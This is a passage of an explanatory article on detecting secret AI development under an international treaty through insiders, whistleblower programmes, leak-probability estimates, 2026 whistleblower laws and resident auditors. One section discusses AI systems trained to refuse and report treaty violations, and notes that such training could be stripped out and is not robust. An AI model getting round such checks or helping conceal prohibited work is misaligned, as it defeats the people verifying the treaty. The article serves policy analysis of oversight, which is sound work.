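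Insiders could also help protect the instruments in data centres. To defeat a chip's security features, a government would need engineers to find a flaw, technicians to tamper with the hardware or factory staff to alter the design, and any of these people could report it. Someone with experience of hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's design normally takes several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail.

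### How a whistleblower programme might work

A hotline would not be enough in a country that films its staff and controls their computers, because encryption cannot hide a message from a camera behind the person typing it. Baker and colleagues therefore want governments to send relevant employees regularly to a building that the inspectors guard, perhaps close to their workplace. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not mark anyone as an informant. The chip maker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, too many to send them all, so inspectors would mostly see those most likely to know something.

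A government might leave out the engineers who matter or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list of visitors with publications and social media, and ask questions that someone in the job should be able to answer. An impostor could also use the visit to report the deception.

Some employees will know a fact that contradicts a declaration without realising that anyone has broken the treaty. The company would load its declarations onto a personal computer, and employees would check the parts about their own work. A representative of each side would be in the room, but neither could see the screen or keyboard, so the inspectors would not learn the company's secrets and the company would find it harder to intimidate the employee. Inspectors could take a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, to check that the company had made the same declaration elsewhere.

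The two sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a suspected violation and suggest where to look, but they could not hand over models, data or code. The two sides would also need to agree beforehand on the inspectors' questions, so that employees could tell their own side if an inspector was trying to learn trade secrets.

Employees also need reasons to take the risk. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Floyd Landis received 22% of the Armstrong settlement under a different law. An AI treaty might produce no fines to share, so governments would probably have to set up a reward fund. Rewards also tempt people to invent violations, and Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after inspectors independently confirm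 the allegation. That rule would have prevented any payment for Curveball's false claims about mobile laboratories.

Both papers propose asylum, and Scher would extend it to the whistleblower's family. Scher also wants leaders to declare publicly that secret AI work is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. One precedent is the CIA director's 1973 order that all employees report activities outside the agency's charter.

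Scher would sponsor research into better lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues agree that a reliable detector would make interviews much stronger, but they do not recommend developing one because governments could abuse it.

Their main reservation is that the success of all these measures depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A government could choose a small group, vet and watch its members, and tell each of them only what they need to know.

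### Why the number of insiders matters

Baker and colleagues counted the "core contributors" that developers listed for three large models, to show how many people work on one. OpenAI listed 85 for GPT-4, Meta listed 222 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 712 for Gemini. The companies defined the term differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who might notice a violation, such as data centre staff.

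Suppose that each of *N* people who know a secret independently has a chance *q* of revealing it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, the same formula applied to Armstrong's drug tests, which is about 1 − e^(−*Nq*) when *q* is small. If *q* is 1%, the chance of a leak is over 99% for 712 people, 57% for 85 and about 10% for 10.

The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true figure for people who work on AI. Insiders also do not act independently, because a government would vet them all in the same way and frighten them with the same threats, much as one doctor planned all of Armstrong's doses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone on a project is too loyal or scared to talk, and otherwise each person has a 2% chance of talking. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 712 people talks falls from over 99% to about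 50%.

### What exposed secrets suggest about the rate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the rate from three real secrets that came out, to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have leaked long ago. The secrets were the US National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. For each one, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and worked out how often each person must have leaked.

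His estimates run from about 4 to 245 leaks per million people per year, 40 to 2,400 times lower than the assumed 1%. Even at the highest rate, a project with 712 insiders would have only a 16% chance of a leak in a year.

Grimes deliberately kept his estimates low by counting everyone who could have known. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000, although he thought far fewer knew. For the FBI he used 500, although only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 had known, his method would give a rate of about 0.44% a year. The table shows how much the estimates depend on the number of people counted.

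| People who know | 1% (assumed) | 0.44% (28 FBI agents) | 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 712 | over 99% | 96% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 222 | 89% | 62% | 5% | 0.09% |
| 85 | 57% | 31% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.004% |

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that three exposed secrets are a biased sample, because nobody knows how many others never came out. This bias makes the estimated rates too high, whereas counting whole institutions makes them too low. Grimes accepts that the sample may be biased but thinks his cautious choices outweigh the problem. A reader quoted in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called Grimes's values "completely unsupportable". Readers also criticized his equations, and he published a correction that affects only the calculation for groups whose size changes over time.

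Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed these secrets had not conspired to keep them. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI laboratory, had taken no part in the fraud, and Edward Snowden was not part of the surveillance plan he discovered. The objection weakens Grimes's argument about conspirators but matters less for a treaty, which could use information from anyone working alongside a secret project. It does suggest counting bystanders as well as participants, but nobody has good figures for bystanders.

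Grimes also wrongly assumes that any leak is enough to expose the secret. Between 1992 and 1997, Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors, who ignored them. Vitaly Stepanov had a similar experience with WADA. The chance of exposure is therefore lower than the chance that somebody talks, and it depends on what the recipient does with the report.

These estimates are too uncertain to predict whether a particular project would leak. But when the leak rate is low, the chance of a leak is nearly proportional to the number of people who know, so a government could reduce its risk by about 90% by cutting a team from 100 people to 10.

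### When AI systems do the research

Until recently, a government that cut its team from 100 to 10 would have lost most of its ability to do the research. AI makes that loss much smaller. Scher expects that by the time a treaty takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research. They are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. Assuming each person has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance that at least one of ten people supervising AI researchers leaks within a year is about 10%, or about 5% if the AI systems finish the work in six months.

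Baker and colleagues reply that some people would still have to know about an undeclared data centre, because somebody has to give the orders, build and maintain it, and oversee what its AI systems do. Their list of people who might know also includes security guards, chip and electricity suppliers, and finance and procurement staff.

Many of these people would know that a data centre exists but not that it violates the treaty. An electrician has no reason to suspect that a site is missing from a declaration, and would expect secrecy on a military site anyway. Inspectors could partly get around this by asking electricians where they have worked and comparing the answers with the declared sites. But this works only if the government sends the inspectors an electrician who worked at an undeclared site.

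Another reply is to have the AI systems report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a treaty could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. It rates this probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but possibly extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

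A government that wanted to cheat could remove this training or leave it out. Baker and colleagues point out that people would have to do this and one of them might talk, but a handful of trusted engineers might be enough. An AI system in an isolated data centre would have no way to contact an inspector. A badly trained system might report innocent work. Scher notes that developers' current methods of making models refuse certain research are not robust.

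A treaty could instead try to keep capable models away from secret projects. Scher proposes tighter security at AI companies and limits on releasing model weights, but doubts that companies could keep out a well-resourced state's hackers.

### Whistleblower laws in 2026

Governments would have to make it safe for AI insiders to speak before relying on them, and the law protects them only partly. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to show why ordinary whistleblower laws are a poor fit. Most protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal.

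According to Sayidali and colleagues, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects safety disclosures only when the risk is "catastrophic", which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who notices an early warning sign may have trouble showing that it could lead to harm on that scale.

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect AI workers nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. American courts already know this standard from the law that covers federal employees. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of reaching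 a vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, also has a section on whistleblowers. All of these were still proposals in August 2026.

Small details of wording could decide whether the Senate bill works. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support it but criticise a clause that protects reports of a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". A company could argue that any response, however feeble, leaves the whistleblower unprotected. The bill also leaves employers free to threaten a foreign employee's visa. Earlier laws had similar gaps. After the Enron scandal, Congress protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud, but the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the complainant worked for a subsidiary.

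The European Union has gone further in practice with the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets people with a professional connection to an AI provider report violations anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the EU's AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and should report back on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines address one cause of the delays in sport and medicine, though an official can meet them without investigating properly.

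Legal protection from retaliation came later than the tool. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU's AI law, the Whistleblowing Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026, for people whose working relationship falls under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool to report a violation but may not be protected.

### Auditors and outside evaluators

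Outsiders stationed at a company could also notice violations. Scher would place full-time auditors in the organisations most likely to do prohibited research, and cites the resident inspectors whom American regulators have kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

Independent organisations already test some new AI models before release, often through a partnership with the developer rather than a paid contract. According to Gitau and colleagues, researchers at these organisations are well placed to notice when a company reports only some of its test results, sets up a test so that it understates what a model can do, or misleads regulators.

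The Senate bill protects a company's employees and independent contractors, but these evaluators usually work for a separate organisation. An evaluator who saw a company mislead regulators about a test result might therefore have less protection than the company's own engineers. Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

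Even with that protection, evaluators would see only the projects that companies chose to show them. They would need to ask about other projects, just as the inspectors at Theranos needed to ask about the rooms they weren't shown.

### Would any of this reach a secret state project?

Whistleblower laws would help least with a government's secret project. The Senate bill protects reports to supervisors, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but an international inspectorate does not clearly fit any of these categories. A government might also treat a report to foreign inspectors about a classified project as espionage. A treaty could require each country to make such reports legal, but a government that was already breaking the treaty's main rule would have little reason to follow this requirement.

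Private visits have the same weakness, because the government would choose whom to send. The inspectors' best clue might be that a well-known researcher has stopped publishing and never appears for an interview. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. That would suit a treaty where companies are the likely violators, but if the country itself is suspected, few witnesses would tell the truth in front of its officials. Baker and colleagues' proposal for checking declarations is safer, because neither side can see the employee's screen.

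Asylum would help only people who can leave their country. The Stepanovs and Grigory Rodchenkov went public about Russian doping after they had left Russia or when they were about to leave. A government with a secret AI project could confiscate the passports of everyone working on it and stop their families from leaving.

Intelligence agencies would not need permission from the government they are monitoring. Scher suggests that they look for unusual chip rentals and hiring, and pose as recruiters to find researchers or chip owners willing to join an illegal project. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START have forbidden countries from interfering with each other's monitoring, and an AI treaty could do the same. But Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint.

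Hiding a data centre can increase the number of people who know about it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that builds one underwater to avoid detection by satellite. It might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose staff could talk or attract the interest of a foreign intelligence agency. A government could choose a more ordinary hiding place, but the data centre would then be easier to see.

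Inspectors should be careful not to read too much into silence. If 50 people know about a secret project for two years and leak at the rate estimated from the 28 FBI agents, the chance that somebody talks is about 35%. Inspectors who had put the chance of such a project at one in five should lower it only to about 14% after two quiet years. With Grimes's highest published rate, the chance of a leak is about 2%, and two quiet years should barely change their estimate.

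A leak would be most useful if it included an address, because inspectors could then ask for access to the building, check its power supply and look for chips. An insider who reported only that a team had invented a prohibited training method would give them much less to check, because the team might have needed only a single server.
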